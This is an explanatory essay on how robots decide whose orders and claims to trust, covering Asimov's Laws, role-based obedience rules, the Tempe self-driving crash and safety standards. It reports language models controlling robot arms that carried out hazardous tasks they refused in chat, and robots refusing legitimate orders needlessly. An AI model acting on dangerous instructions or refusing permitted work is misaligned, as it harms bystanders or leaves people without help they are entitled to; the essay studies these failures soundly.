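# How robots should judge whom to trust: rules and guidance against human deception

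## What does a robot have to judge before it acts on what a person says?

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary speech, often from whoever is nearby. Some of those people have no right to give the instruction, some pass on false information, and a few pretend to be someone else. By the 1940s, science-fiction writers were proposing rules for robots' obedience to people, and engineers have since built their own rules into working machines.

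Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study how people and robots interact, give the example of a caretaker robot in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017). The robot goes to a public park with an elderly woman, who dozes off on a bench. A prankster walks by and orders the robot to buy him a pizza. Because the robot has a duty to obey humans, it sets off at once to find a pizzeria, leaving the woman asleep with nobody to look after her.

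The prankster only gave this robot an order, meaning an utterance or signal intended to make the robot do or stop doing something, such as "buy me a pizza" or a raised palm. If he had added "she asked me to send you", he would have made a claim, which is a statement of fact made to the robot and can be false. Orders are neither true nor false, so the ability to detect every lie would not have stopped the robot from going for the pizza.

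### Five separate questions

The robot in the park settled one question and acted as if it had settled five:

1. Is this a human?
2. Which human is it?
3. Does this person have authority for this order?
4. Are the person's claims true?
5. Is the act permissible, whoever asks?

The prankster was certainly human, but a human voice in a park might belong to the woman's daughter, her doctor or a bored teenager. Telling them apart takes authentication, which means checking that people are who they say they are, for instance by having the daughter type in a PIN. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more narrowly, as proving that one possesses and controls something tied to one's account, such as a password. Under that definition, the PIN shows only that the person typing has the daughter's PIN, and that person is usually the daughter. Impersonators, who deceive others about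 their identity or role, can exploit the difference between having the PIN and being the daughter. Impersonation doesn't require words. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of wearing a police uniform when one is not a police officer.

Even when a robot knows exactly who is speaking, it has to judge whether that person has authority, the right to give it a particular kind of order. A daughter may be entitled to send the robot for groceries but not to have it change her mother's medication. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot whose job is to stay available in the common area of a care home. A resident asks it to come and help in their room, and the robot goes. It has identified the resident correctly, and in general it should help residents, but this resident doesn't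 have the authority to release it from its post.

People with full authority can also be wrong. In another Scientific American example, a busy owner sends a household robot to carry olive oil to the dining table and then tells it to pour, not realising that it is still in the kitchen. The oil lands on a hot stovetop and starts a fire. The owner had every right to give the order but was mistaken about where the robot was. Credibility, or how likely a person's claims are to be true, varies independently of authority. An off-duty nurse who passes the bench and remarks that the woman looks dehydrated is credible on that point but has no right to send the robot on errands.

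Deception, unlike an honest mistake, means deliberately causing the robot to hold a false belief, for example by telling it that the stove is off when the speaker knows it is on. A "belief" here can simply be a stored statement that the robot acts on; it needn't imply a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, deception has to succeed, so a lie that the robot disregards is only an attempt. A true statement can also deceive if the speaker chooses it to suggest something false. On one widely held view, the deceiver has to work through evidence, so planting a false belief by operating on someone's brain is not deception. By the same reasoning, breaking into a robot's memory and editing it is tampering, which needs different remedies.

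A robot also has to judge whether the act itself is permissible. Briggs and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a robot for one more floor plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to give the order and claimed nothing false, but the result is still theft. Some acts are impermissible no matter who requests them, so checking permissibility first can sometimes make the other checks unnecessary. Often, though, permissibility depends on facts that people supply. Briggs and colleagues suggest that if the contractor had specifically asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken the order to imply that it had consent. A dishonest contractor could exploit that inference to get the robot to steal.

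Trust here means a robot's readiness to act on a person's order or claim without full proof. For example, a robot can reasonably trust a visitor enough to bring them a glass of water without asking for a badge.

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) proposes a similar checklist of five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do the thing, is physically able to, is free to do it now, has an obligation to do it because of its social role, and would violate no norm by doing it. The conditions about role and norms match the questions of authority and permissibility, and the paper's logical rules keep them separate. The other three concern the robot's own abilities. None of the five covers whether the speaker is human, who the speaker is, or whether the speaker's claims are true.

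### The Three Laws

The most famous rules for robots leave out even more. Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, first stated all three together in his story "Runaround" in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, and credited his editor John W. Campbell with formulating them. In order of priority:

1. First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being"; nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
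2. Second Law: a robot "must obey orders given it by human beings", with an exception "where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", but only as long as doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) describes the laws as primarily a literary device, meant to support a series of stories. Asimov was pleased that their wording had "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with plots, but that ambiguity is less useful in rules for a robot that has to look after somebody.

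Asimov's Laws protect "human beings" but do not define the term, and many of his plots depend on that omission. The Second Law gives every human the authority to command a robot. Clarke points out that the Laws place no group of people above any other, so even the robot's owner has no special claim to obedience. If the owner tells the robot to ignore strangers, a stranger can countermand the order. The robot therefore has no reason to find out which human is speaking.

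The pizza order is valid under the Second Law, but the First Law's ban on harmful inaction might block it if leaving a sleeping woman alone counts as letting her come to harm. That depends on how much danger the robot thinks she is in, and the prankster could lower the estimate with one sentence, such as "her daughter is just coming". The Laws don't tell the robot whether to believe him. They also only partly cover which actions are permissible, since the First Law covers injury to people but no Law explicitly protects the neighbour's fence.

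Terry Pratchett later filled one of the gaps as a joke. In his novel *Going Postal*, as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a golem may not harm a human being unless a duly constituted authority orders it to. This adds the missing check on authority, but as an exception to the ban on harm, the one place where a robot would be safer without it.

### Hand-written rules, learned behaviour and language models

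Whether a robot can consider these questions depends on what controls it. Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still do narrow, repetitive tasks, controlled by a fixed program or a remote human operator. Robots that respond more flexibly to people use three broad methods, which designers often combine.

Some robots run on logical rules that programmers write by hand. The rules set out in advance the conditions for acting on an order, and the software checks those conditions against stored facts. Briggs and Scheutz did this with a NAO, a humanoid robot about 23 inches tall. A person ordered the robot to walk forward while it stood at the edge of a table. Its sonar found no surface ahead, the software stored that fact, and the robot refused and explained why. When the person repeated the order, a rule that classed the move as unsafe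 blocked it before the robot tried. A major advantage of this method is that an engineer can trace each refusal to a particular rule, but the robot can't account for anything the rules leave out. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge in Scientific American that their robot could detect only hazards in front of it.

A robot that learns from data has no such list of conditions. In the commonest version, engineers record experts performing tasks and adjust a model until it produces similar movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the resulting "policy" as a conditional probability distribution, which one can write as

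p(a₍t+1₎, …, a₍t+k₎ | o₍t₎, l)

The formula gives the probability of each possible sequence of the robot's next k movements (the a's), given what the robot senses now (o) and, optionally, an instruction in language (l). No term stands for the speaker, who can affect the result only through the words of the instruction or by showing up in what the robot senses. Unless the training examples happened to include people the robot should refuse, it has had no chance to learn that owners and pranksters differ. Briggs and colleagues add that systems that learn purely from human behaviour have no explicit principle to cite when asked why they obeyed.

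The third method uses a language model, an AI system trained on text and often images, to interpret what a person says. The language model usually plans the task while another system controls the robot's movements. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, compare Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 to a "high-level brain". It talks with people and works out the steps of a task, then passes the movements to a separate learned model. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes how language models also write robot programs and design training signals. Some language models now control the robot directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for simulated robot arms. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 robot policies on the public ranking. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88%.

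A language model can tell a request such as "buy me a pizza" from a claim such as "I am her son", and developers can give it guidance in ordinary language, in what researchers call a robot constitution. But a model that refuses a dangerous request in text may still carry it out when it controls a robot's arms. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five hazardous instructions, such as pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when users made them in text. When the same models directed a simulated robot's grippers from camera images, they refused 19%, or 18% if they were told what the objects were. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. In the pouring task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials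 and went ahead in 18 of those 21.

Every model refused less often once it had a robot to control, though the exact percentages may not hold for other hazards because each task had only one wording. Nobody in these trials impersonated anyone. The models failed on permissibility, the one question a robot can consider without knowing anything about the speaker.

### Two opposite errors

A robot can believe or obey too readily, as in the park. It can also refuse legitimate people, like a daughter whose face it fails to recognise under a winter hat. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the robot never observes authority or honesty directly. It has to decide how much evidence, such as a face, a voice, a badge or a plausible story, is enough to act on. Honest people sometimes have weak evidence and impostors sometimes have strong evidence, so the robot will misjudge some people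 whatever it decides, and requiring more evidence stops more honest people as well as more impostors.

Suppose a hospital robot receives 1,000 orders a day, ten of them from impostors. If its identity check stops 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate orders, one impostor gets through each day and about 50 legitimate orders fail, more than five for every impostor caught. If a stricter check stops 99% of impostors but rejects 20% of legitimate orders, an impostor gets through only once in ten days, but about 200 legitimate orders fail every day. Staff would probably start bypassing the robot well before its check became that strict.

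*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) reports the same trade-off between preventing harm and refusing needlessly, in a simulation where a robot receives safe and risky orders and has only a noisy estimate of the risk. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky orders. One that refused whenever the estimate passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A robot trained by trial and error reduced it to 0.5%, but refused 19.2 times per episode, with only 78% of refusals justified. By these figures, needless refusals rose from about one per episode to about four. The simulated people never lied, so the experiment concerns misjudged risk rather than deception, but a robot that might be deceived also has to decide how readily to refuse.

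With evidence of a given quality, the robot must trade one error against the other, but better evidence can reduce both. The simulated robot could ask for clarification, which halved the noise in its next estimate, or suggest a safer alternative. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed both options in a separate set of runs, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% of risky orders. The robot's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both needless and missed refusals, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46. Asking for clarification helps less against a deceiver, who may answer with another lie, so the robot needs evidence that the speaker doesn't control.

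Whom a robot should obey also depends on the order. Bringing water to the wrong person does almost no harm, while unlocking a medicine cabinet for the wrong person could kill someone. In most cases, a robot should probably accept "stop" from anyone, since a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds and a missed one may injure somebody. A robotic security guard is an exception because, as Clarke observes, an attacker could neutralise it simply by telling it to wait.

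## How does a robot decide who counts as human?

Even a robot that stops for anyone who says "stop" has to work out whether a person is there. The Three Laws never define "human being", and Clarke argues that this omission leaves robots open to manipulation. A manufacturer could give a robot any of several slightly different descriptions of a human, based on skin colour, height or accent. The robot would then follow the Laws perfectly, but only towards people who matched its description. Whoever writes the description therefore controls whom the Laws protect, and can change that without changing the Laws. Asimov's robots reach this conclusion in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), in a line that Clarke quotes: the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be".

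### Asimov's test cases

Much of the novel's evidence comes from Solaria, a planet whose people have left their robots behind. D.G. Baley, a ship's captain from another world, lands there with Gladia, a woman born on Solaria. Two ships had landed before his, and neither survived more than a few hours. According to the Asimov Fandom wiki's *Robots and Empire* entry, Baley tries to question the overseer of an estate, a robot that looks like a woman, and it attacks him at once. The wiki's *R. Landaree* entry explains that the overseer recognises people as human only if they speak with an authentic Solarian accent. The First Law still binds the overseer, but it doesn't protect Baley because the overseer doesn't count him as human.

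The definition also endangers the Solarians who wrote it. Baley realises that a Solarian whose accent slipped for a moment could be attacked. A Solarian who couldn't speak would be no safer, while an intruder who imitated the accent or played a recording of it might pass unharmed. Even meeting the definition offers limited protection, because the overseer accepts that Gladia is human but this doesn't override its instructions to destroy intruders.

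Other robots in the novel settle on a much broader definition, which Clarke also quotes: "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". This would cover Baley, as well as a person with an artificial heart or a prosthetic arm. But a robot can't see what species something belongs to. It has to rely on signs such as height, warmth, voice or outline, and some people lack some of them.

A deceiver can exploit the absence of a trait that a robot expects humans to have. In Asimov's *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, the people of Sirius are all tall and look similar after generations of selective breeding. One of them persuades his robot that Bigman Jones, a much shorter man, isn't human, and the robot nearly kills Jones. The owner didn't have to reprogram the robot, because its narrow experience of humans made his false claim believable.

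In "Evidence", a story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), everyone agrees on what a human is, but nobody can find out whether Stephen Byerley is one. Byerley is a district attorney running for mayor, and his opponent, Francis Quinn, alleges that he is a robot who never eats or sleeps. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, hands Byerley an apple, and he bites into it. She says this proves nothing, because anyone who could build such a good imitation of a man would have made it able to eat. An X-ray might settle the matter, but Byerley wears a shield against it and cites his right to privacy. Robots have no such right, but Quinn would first have to prove that Byerley is a robot.

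That leaves Byerley's behaviour. Every robot in the story has to obey the Three Laws, so if Byerley breaks one of them, he is human. If he keeps them, Calvin says, he may be a robot or "may simply be a very good man". Probability theory gives the same answer. Keeping the Laws multiplies the odds that he is a robot by

P(keeps the Laws | robot) / P(keeps the Laws | human)

The top of this fraction is 1. If a man would keep the Laws half the time, the bottom is 0.5, so good conduct doubles the odds that he is a robot. If he would keep them 95% of the time, the bottom is 0.95 and good conduct raises the odds by only about 5%, so the better the man is, the less his good conduct helps anyone tell whether he is a robot.

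At a public speech, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, and Calvin tells a reporter that he is human. Byerley later admits that his own campaign had spread the rumour that he couldn't hit a man, to provoke such a challenge. Calvin then remarks that a robot could strike a man without breaking the First Law if the "man" were another robot. If the heckler was a robot, the punch doesn't show that Byerley is human, and nobody had examined the heckler. Byerley had also set up the test himself, so it is poor evidence however many people were watching.

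### Detecting bodies without defining humans

Engineers can often avoid the problem by having a machine respond to physical signs. A passive infrared sensor responds when something warm crosses its view, though a person stands out less in a hot room. Motion detectors compare successive readings and can miss someone who has fainted. Software trained on images can pick out the shape of a person, but a wheelchair, a blanket or a large box changes that shape.

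Many industrial safety systems don't need any of these signs, because they monitor a zone and stop the machine when anything enters it. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the opening to the machine, and it triggers a stop when an object interrupts a beam. A laser scanner sweeps the floor, times the reflections to measure distance, and triggers a stop if anything, whether Bigman Jones or a crate, comes closer than a set boundary. A pressure mat triggers a stop when something heavy enough lands on it.

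Engineers still need to know something about humans to decide where the boundary goes. In simplified form, the minimum distance from the hazard is

distance = walking speed × time the machine takes to stop

If people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the machine needs half a second to stop, the boundary has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. A person who runs may reach the machine before it stops.

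A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application and the cell around it. The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The Robot Report describes Part 2 as guidance on design and safeguarding that emphasises risk assessment, so engineers have to consider who could get hurt and how before installation.

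The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, an automation supplier, it refers instead to collaborative tasks, during which the robot application and the operator are "within the same safeguarded space". Stopping for every intrusion would make these tasks impossible, so engineers may limit the robot's speed or force. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists among the changes to Part 1 a method for testing the maximum force of one class of robots. A force limit doesn't require the robot to detect anything, because the same limit applies whether the arm touches a person or an object.

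These rules don't cover every robot. According to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), Part 2 excludes law enforcement and military uses, where a robot might have to distinguish the people it protects from the people it acts against. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, which ISO first published in 2014. A care robot can't treat a whole bedroom as a forbidden zone, because it has to approach the person in the bed.

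### The Tempe crash

A car on a public road can't stop for everything near it either, so it has to predict what will cross its path. In 2018 Uber was testing a car whose software based those predictions partly on how it classified each object. On the night of 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

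| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
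| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car reported no sensor faults and tracked Herzberg until the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Nobody at Uber had meant to exclude anyone, but the software's criteria for a pedestrian depended partly on location, much as the Solarian overseer's criteria for a human depended on accent.

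Each classification carried an assumption about how the object would move. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. Even the right label might not have helped immediately, because away from a crosswalk the software had to classify someone continuously as a pedestrian before it could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross.

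The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the design suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the design also ruled out maximum braking just to soften a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

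Earlier braking could have prevented the crash. The design allowed the car to decelerate at up to 7 m/s², with the deceleration increasing at up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in just over two seconds. The software had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before the car needed to start braking to stop in time.

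Several other things went wrong. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car's built-in Volvo collision-avoidance system was off because Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

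Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Protection and obedience need different tests

Herzberg needed the car to treat her as a possible person while its software was still unsure what she was. In general, a robot that is deciding what to avoid hitting should use a broad definition of a human, because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. Let p be the probability that an object is a person, H the harm from hitting a person, and C the cost of a needless stop. If stopping would prevent the harm, the robot should stop whenever

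p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Suppose a needless stop wastes one minute, and an injury is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes of work, or about 69 days. The robot should then stop if there is more than one chance in 100,000 that the object is a person. Many people would consider an injury far worse than that, which would lower the threshold.

Obedience is different, because even a robot that is certain a speaker is human still has to determine whether that person may give the order. Suppose 2,000 people pass through a hospital in a day and only three of them may order a robot to unlock the medicine cabinet. A robot that recognised humans perfectly and obeyed all of them would also unlock it for any of the other 1,997 who asked. Some legitimate orders don't come from a human, such as a fire alarm's signal to clear a corridor.

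A robot that met Byerley could safely avoid hitting him in case he was human. If he turned out to be a machine, the robot's care would have been unnecessary but harmless. Obeying him because he seemed human would be much riskier, since anyone who could build such a convincing imitation could use it to command other robots.

Narrowing the definition of "human" to people worth obeying is dangerous, as Asimov's story "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" shows. Two robots agree that they must obey a human who is, in words that Clarke quotes, "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order. They then disregard "shape and form", and one robot judges the other to be a human "more fit than the others". By the end they regard themselves as the only true humans, and the only ones to whom the Laws apply. If a robot uses separate tests for whom to obey and whom to protect, a small child can lack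 the authority to give orders and still be someone the robot must not hurt.

A broad definition of "human" works best for the First Law's ban on injuring people. It works less well for the ban on harmful inaction, which can require a robot to leave what it is doing. If the caretaker robot in the park had to rescue anything that might be human, the prankster could lure it away from the sleeping woman by throwing a doll into a pond. Leaving could put her at risk, so the robot needs stronger evidence that a person is in the water than it would need before steering around the doll.

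Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in traffic. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. The NTSB found that in 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The investigators didn't attribute these collisions to needless braking, but a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would probably be rear-ended more often.

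### Dummies and pictures

A broad definition of "human" could let people stop a robot with a shop mannequin or a life-size photograph. For a machine that monitors a zone, this adds little to the existing problem, because a chair in the same place would also stop it. Test engineers even rely on dummies, pulling them across a track to check that a car brakes for pedestrians.

Robots that recognise people by camera are easier to fool, since a picture of a person may make them stop when nothing is in the way. A laser scanner can detect that a photograph is flat, and a thermal camera may show that a mannequin is cold. The robot should slow down while it makes these checks, whereas Uber's design delayed braking while it checked. If doubt remains, a delivery robot can pass the object slowly at a safe distance without deciding whether it is a person, or ask a human operator to look.

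A dummy can still do real damage in some cases. A thief might use one to trap a security robot in a corridor, or a prankster might delay a robot that is carrying blood to an operating theatre. Frequent false stops can also tempt staff to switch off a safety system. Better sensors and alternative routes reduce these problems, but a designer who responds by narrowing the definition of a human puts real people at risk, especially those who look least like the training examples.

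Tricking a robot into treating a person as an object is more dangerous than the reverse. Someone who wants a robot to hurt a person may say "that's only a dummy, carry on", which is roughly what happened to Bigman Jones. A robot can let any passer-by add something to the list of things it must not hit, because a lie will usually cause no more than a detour. But it needs evidence from its own sensors before it takes anything off that list, even if its owner asks.

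## Whose orders should a robot obey?

A robot can protect everyone who might be human without obeying them all, but the Second Law gives them all the same right to command it. As Clarke observed, even the owner ranks no higher than anyone else, so if a stranger overrides the owner's order, the owner can only respond by giving another order, which the stranger can also override.

### Equal authority

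Suppose an owner tells her robot to water the roses, and a passer-by tells it to dig them up. Neither order would hurt anyone, so the Second Law gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other. If the robot obeys the latest order, the passer-by can override the owner by speaking after her, so she has to stand guard over it. If it obeys the earliest, he can get his way by giving his order first. If it picks a speaker at random, he gets his way half the time, or three-quarters of the time if he brings two friends who give the same order.

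Asimov's robots sometimes can't break such ties. In a passage Clarke quotes from one of the later novels, two contradictory orders of roughly equal force put a robot into "roblock", a kind of mental freeze. More sophisticated robots avoid this by choosing one course unpredictably and sticking to it. If the passer-by only wanted to stop the roses from being watered, a freeze would be enough.

The force of an order in these stories can also depend on how a person gives it. In "Runaround", an engineer on Mercury casually sends a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, without mentioning that lives may depend on it. Caustic vapours surround the deposit, and Speedy, an expensive model, has an unusually strong Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. Speedy circles the deposit at the distance where the weak order and the strong self-protection balance, and never reaches it. Briggs and colleagues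 point out that mentioning the urgency would have prevented the deadlock. A stranger who wanted to destroy the robot could presumably have sent it into the vapours by lying about the urgency.

Clarke notes that a robot appears to have to dismantle itself if any human tells it to, because obedience also outranks self-protection. On some planets in the later novels, robots have a stronger Third Law and would question such an order until they heard a legitimate reason. But they don't check whether the speaker has the right to destroy somebody else's property, so a stranger with a good enough story could still persuade a robot to destroy itself.

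There is still a case for treating everyone's orders equally. Clarke relates this to the egalitarian principles behind most democracies, and contrasts it with the usual assumption that a computer system exists mainly to benefit its owner. Other people also have an interest in how a robot behaves, such as someone it is about to run over. In "Evidence", Calvin defends the Laws by comparing them with ordinary human ethics. According to *Three Laws of Robotics*, an old copy of a Wikipedia article, she likens the Second Law to society's expectation that people obey recognised authorities such as doctors and teachers. But only doctors have a doctor's authority, and it covers only medicine, whereas the Second Law lets any human give a robot orders on any subject.

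Randall Garrett's stories about a robot spaceship named McGuire go to the opposite extreme. The engineers can't define "human being" for the ship, so they build it to accept one master, the first man who gives it orders after activation. This prevents conflicting orders as long as the master doesn't contradict himself. A man called Oak becomes the master only because he spoke first.

### Obedience by role

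In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, proposed replacements for all Three Laws. Their Second Law says a robot must respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". Responding includes more than obeying, so a robot that meets someone in a hospital corridor might say "excuse me". A robot in a public place might let a bystander report a fire, even though the bystander has no right to send it on errands.

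How fully a robot has to respond to someone depends on its relationship with them. Murphy and Woods suggest that it might ignore a hacker completely. Someone who exceeds their authority might get a polite "please have your superior confirm your request", or a warning that interfering with a law enforcement robot may be a violation. Asking for confirmation lets an honest junior employee get the request approved but forces an impostor to involve someone else. It works best if the robot contacts the superior itself, since otherwise an accomplice could pose as the superior.

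One of Murphy and Woods's other two laws forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other requires the robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly between it and others. Murphy and Woods object that Asimov makes the robot responsible for safety, when the law treats it as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable. On their view, the people who deploy a robot can't leave it to work out whose orders to obey once it is in use.

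A person's role needn't give them complete control. For example, aircraft software may prevent a pilot from overriding some of its commands when there is very little time to react, even though the pilot is in charge of the aircraft.

"As appropriate" leaves most of the work to the designer. A robot needs to know which roles exist, what each one entitles people to order, and who holds it. Murphy and Woods acknowledge that recognising roles will take a significant research effort. Briggs and colleagues give an example of a robot that can't represent relationships at all: a random person in the street says "please follow me", and it does. The care-home robot that left its post made a subtler mistake, about its duties at that moment. Authority therefore has to relate at least three things:

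authority(person, order, situation)

A nurse may be entitled to send a robot for bandages during her shift but not after the hospital has dismissed her.

### Supervisors and administrators

Briggs and Scheutz turned part of this into working software. Their five conditions for accepting an order are what linguists call felicity conditions, which must hold for an utterance to have its intended effect. "You're fired", for instance, has no effect unless the speaker has the power to dismiss the listener. If a nurse tells a robot to take a tray to room 12, the robot must know how to deliver a tray, be able to carry this one, be free to go now, have a role that obliges it to do this for her, and violate no norm by going.

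In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman restates the condition about the robot's role as whether the robot believes the speaker has the authority to give the order. The robot can understand an order without accepting it. When someone asks "Could you deliver the package?", the software infers that the person wants a delivery and stores that as a fact about the person. Further rules then determine whether the robot adopts the delivery as its own goal.

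In the rules, α is the robot, β is the person and φ is what the person wants done. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The main rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and nothing permits it not to. Obligations come from social roles:

obl_R1(α, β, φ) ∨ … ∨ obl_Rn(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

One role that creates an obligation towards the speaker is enough. Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules for two such roles. The supervisor rule is:

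want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl_R1(α, β, φ)

If the robot's superior wants something, the robot has to do it, unless it is on a list of things that only an administrator may order. The administrator rule covers that list:

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl_R2(α, β, φ)

In the published demonstration, a person identified in the software as CommX tells the robot to sit down. The language software records that CommX wants this, and the robot has a script for sitting. CommX is the robot's superior and sitting isn't on the administrator's list, so the supervisor rule creates an obligation to obey. Nothing in the robot's memory marks sitting as unsafe, so the robot isn't permitted to refuse. It adopts the goal, says "Okay" and sits.

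In another video, somebody asks a robot called Dempster to switch off its obstacle detection, and it refuses, replying, "You are not authorized to do that" (World Economic Forum, 2015). The speaker lacks the necessary authority, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2015). Suppose Dempster has this person on record as its supervisor but not as its administrator. The supervisor rule doesn't apply because switching off obstacle detection is on the administrator's list, and the administrator rule doesn't apply because the speaker isn't an administrator. Dempster therefore has no obligation to obey, and it can refuse without working out whether switching off obstacle detection would be dangerous.

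The two rules give these results for an order that is otherwise acceptable:

| The robot's record of the speaker | Ordinary order | Order on the administrator's list |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Refuse | Refuse |
| Superior only | Accept | Refuse |
| Administrator only | Refuse | Accept |
| Superior and administrator | Accept | Accept |

Briggs and Scheutz clearly mean an administrator's authority to include a supervisor's, but their formulas grant it only if the administrator is also recorded as the robot's superior. Without that record, an administrator can switch off obstacle detection but can't get the robot to sit down. An engineer can find and fix a gap like this because the rules are explicit.

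The list of administrator-only orders is a greater risk, because a supervisor can give any order that nobody thought to put on it. A more cautious design would list the ordinary orders and leave everything else to the administrator, though this would interrupt the administrator more often. Changing people's roles also has to be on the administrator's list, or a supervisor could tell the robot to record a promotion. Somebody has to appoint the first administrator before any of these rules can help, and a robot that accepts whoever speaks first as administrator has McGuire's problem.

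Even an administrator's order has to pass a safety rule:

unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

Every agent may refuse to pursue an unsafe goal, whoever gave the order. A goal counts as unsafe if it might harm any agent, including the robot. Ackerman points out that this reverses the order of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot disobeys to avoid damage to itself. It would refuse an order to dismantle itself from its owner as well as from a stranger, unless someone wrote an exception. But the protection depends on what the robot believes. CommX got it to walk off the edge of a table by promising to catch it.

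These videos show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Briggs and Scheutz called for systematic tests with a wider range of orders and situations. Their two roles also don't limit a person's authority by place, time or subject, so the current rules couldn't keep the care-home robot at its post if the resident counted as its superior. Developers of language models likewise rank instructions by source.

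Clarke argues that somebody else should be able to review and override the decisions of the most senior party in any hierarchy, as in a government with separate branches. A hospital robot, for example, might require two administrators to agree before it switches off a safety system. This would stop a lone impostor, but it would also prevent an honest administrator in a hurry from acting alone.

### How people take a refusal

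A robot that checks roles will refuse a lot of people, many of them honest. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower and became more visibly distressed if the participant persisted. It gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who heard the protest while other towers were still standing sent the robot to a different one. Most of them tried the red tower again later, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task while the robot was still refusing.

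A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the participants had the right to give the order, so the experiments measured the effect of the robot's protest, not the effect of a speaker's lack of authority. They suggest that many people will accept a robot's "no". A robot that checks authority shouldn't give in to repeated orders as this one did, because asking a fourth time provides no new evidence that the speaker has the right to give the order.

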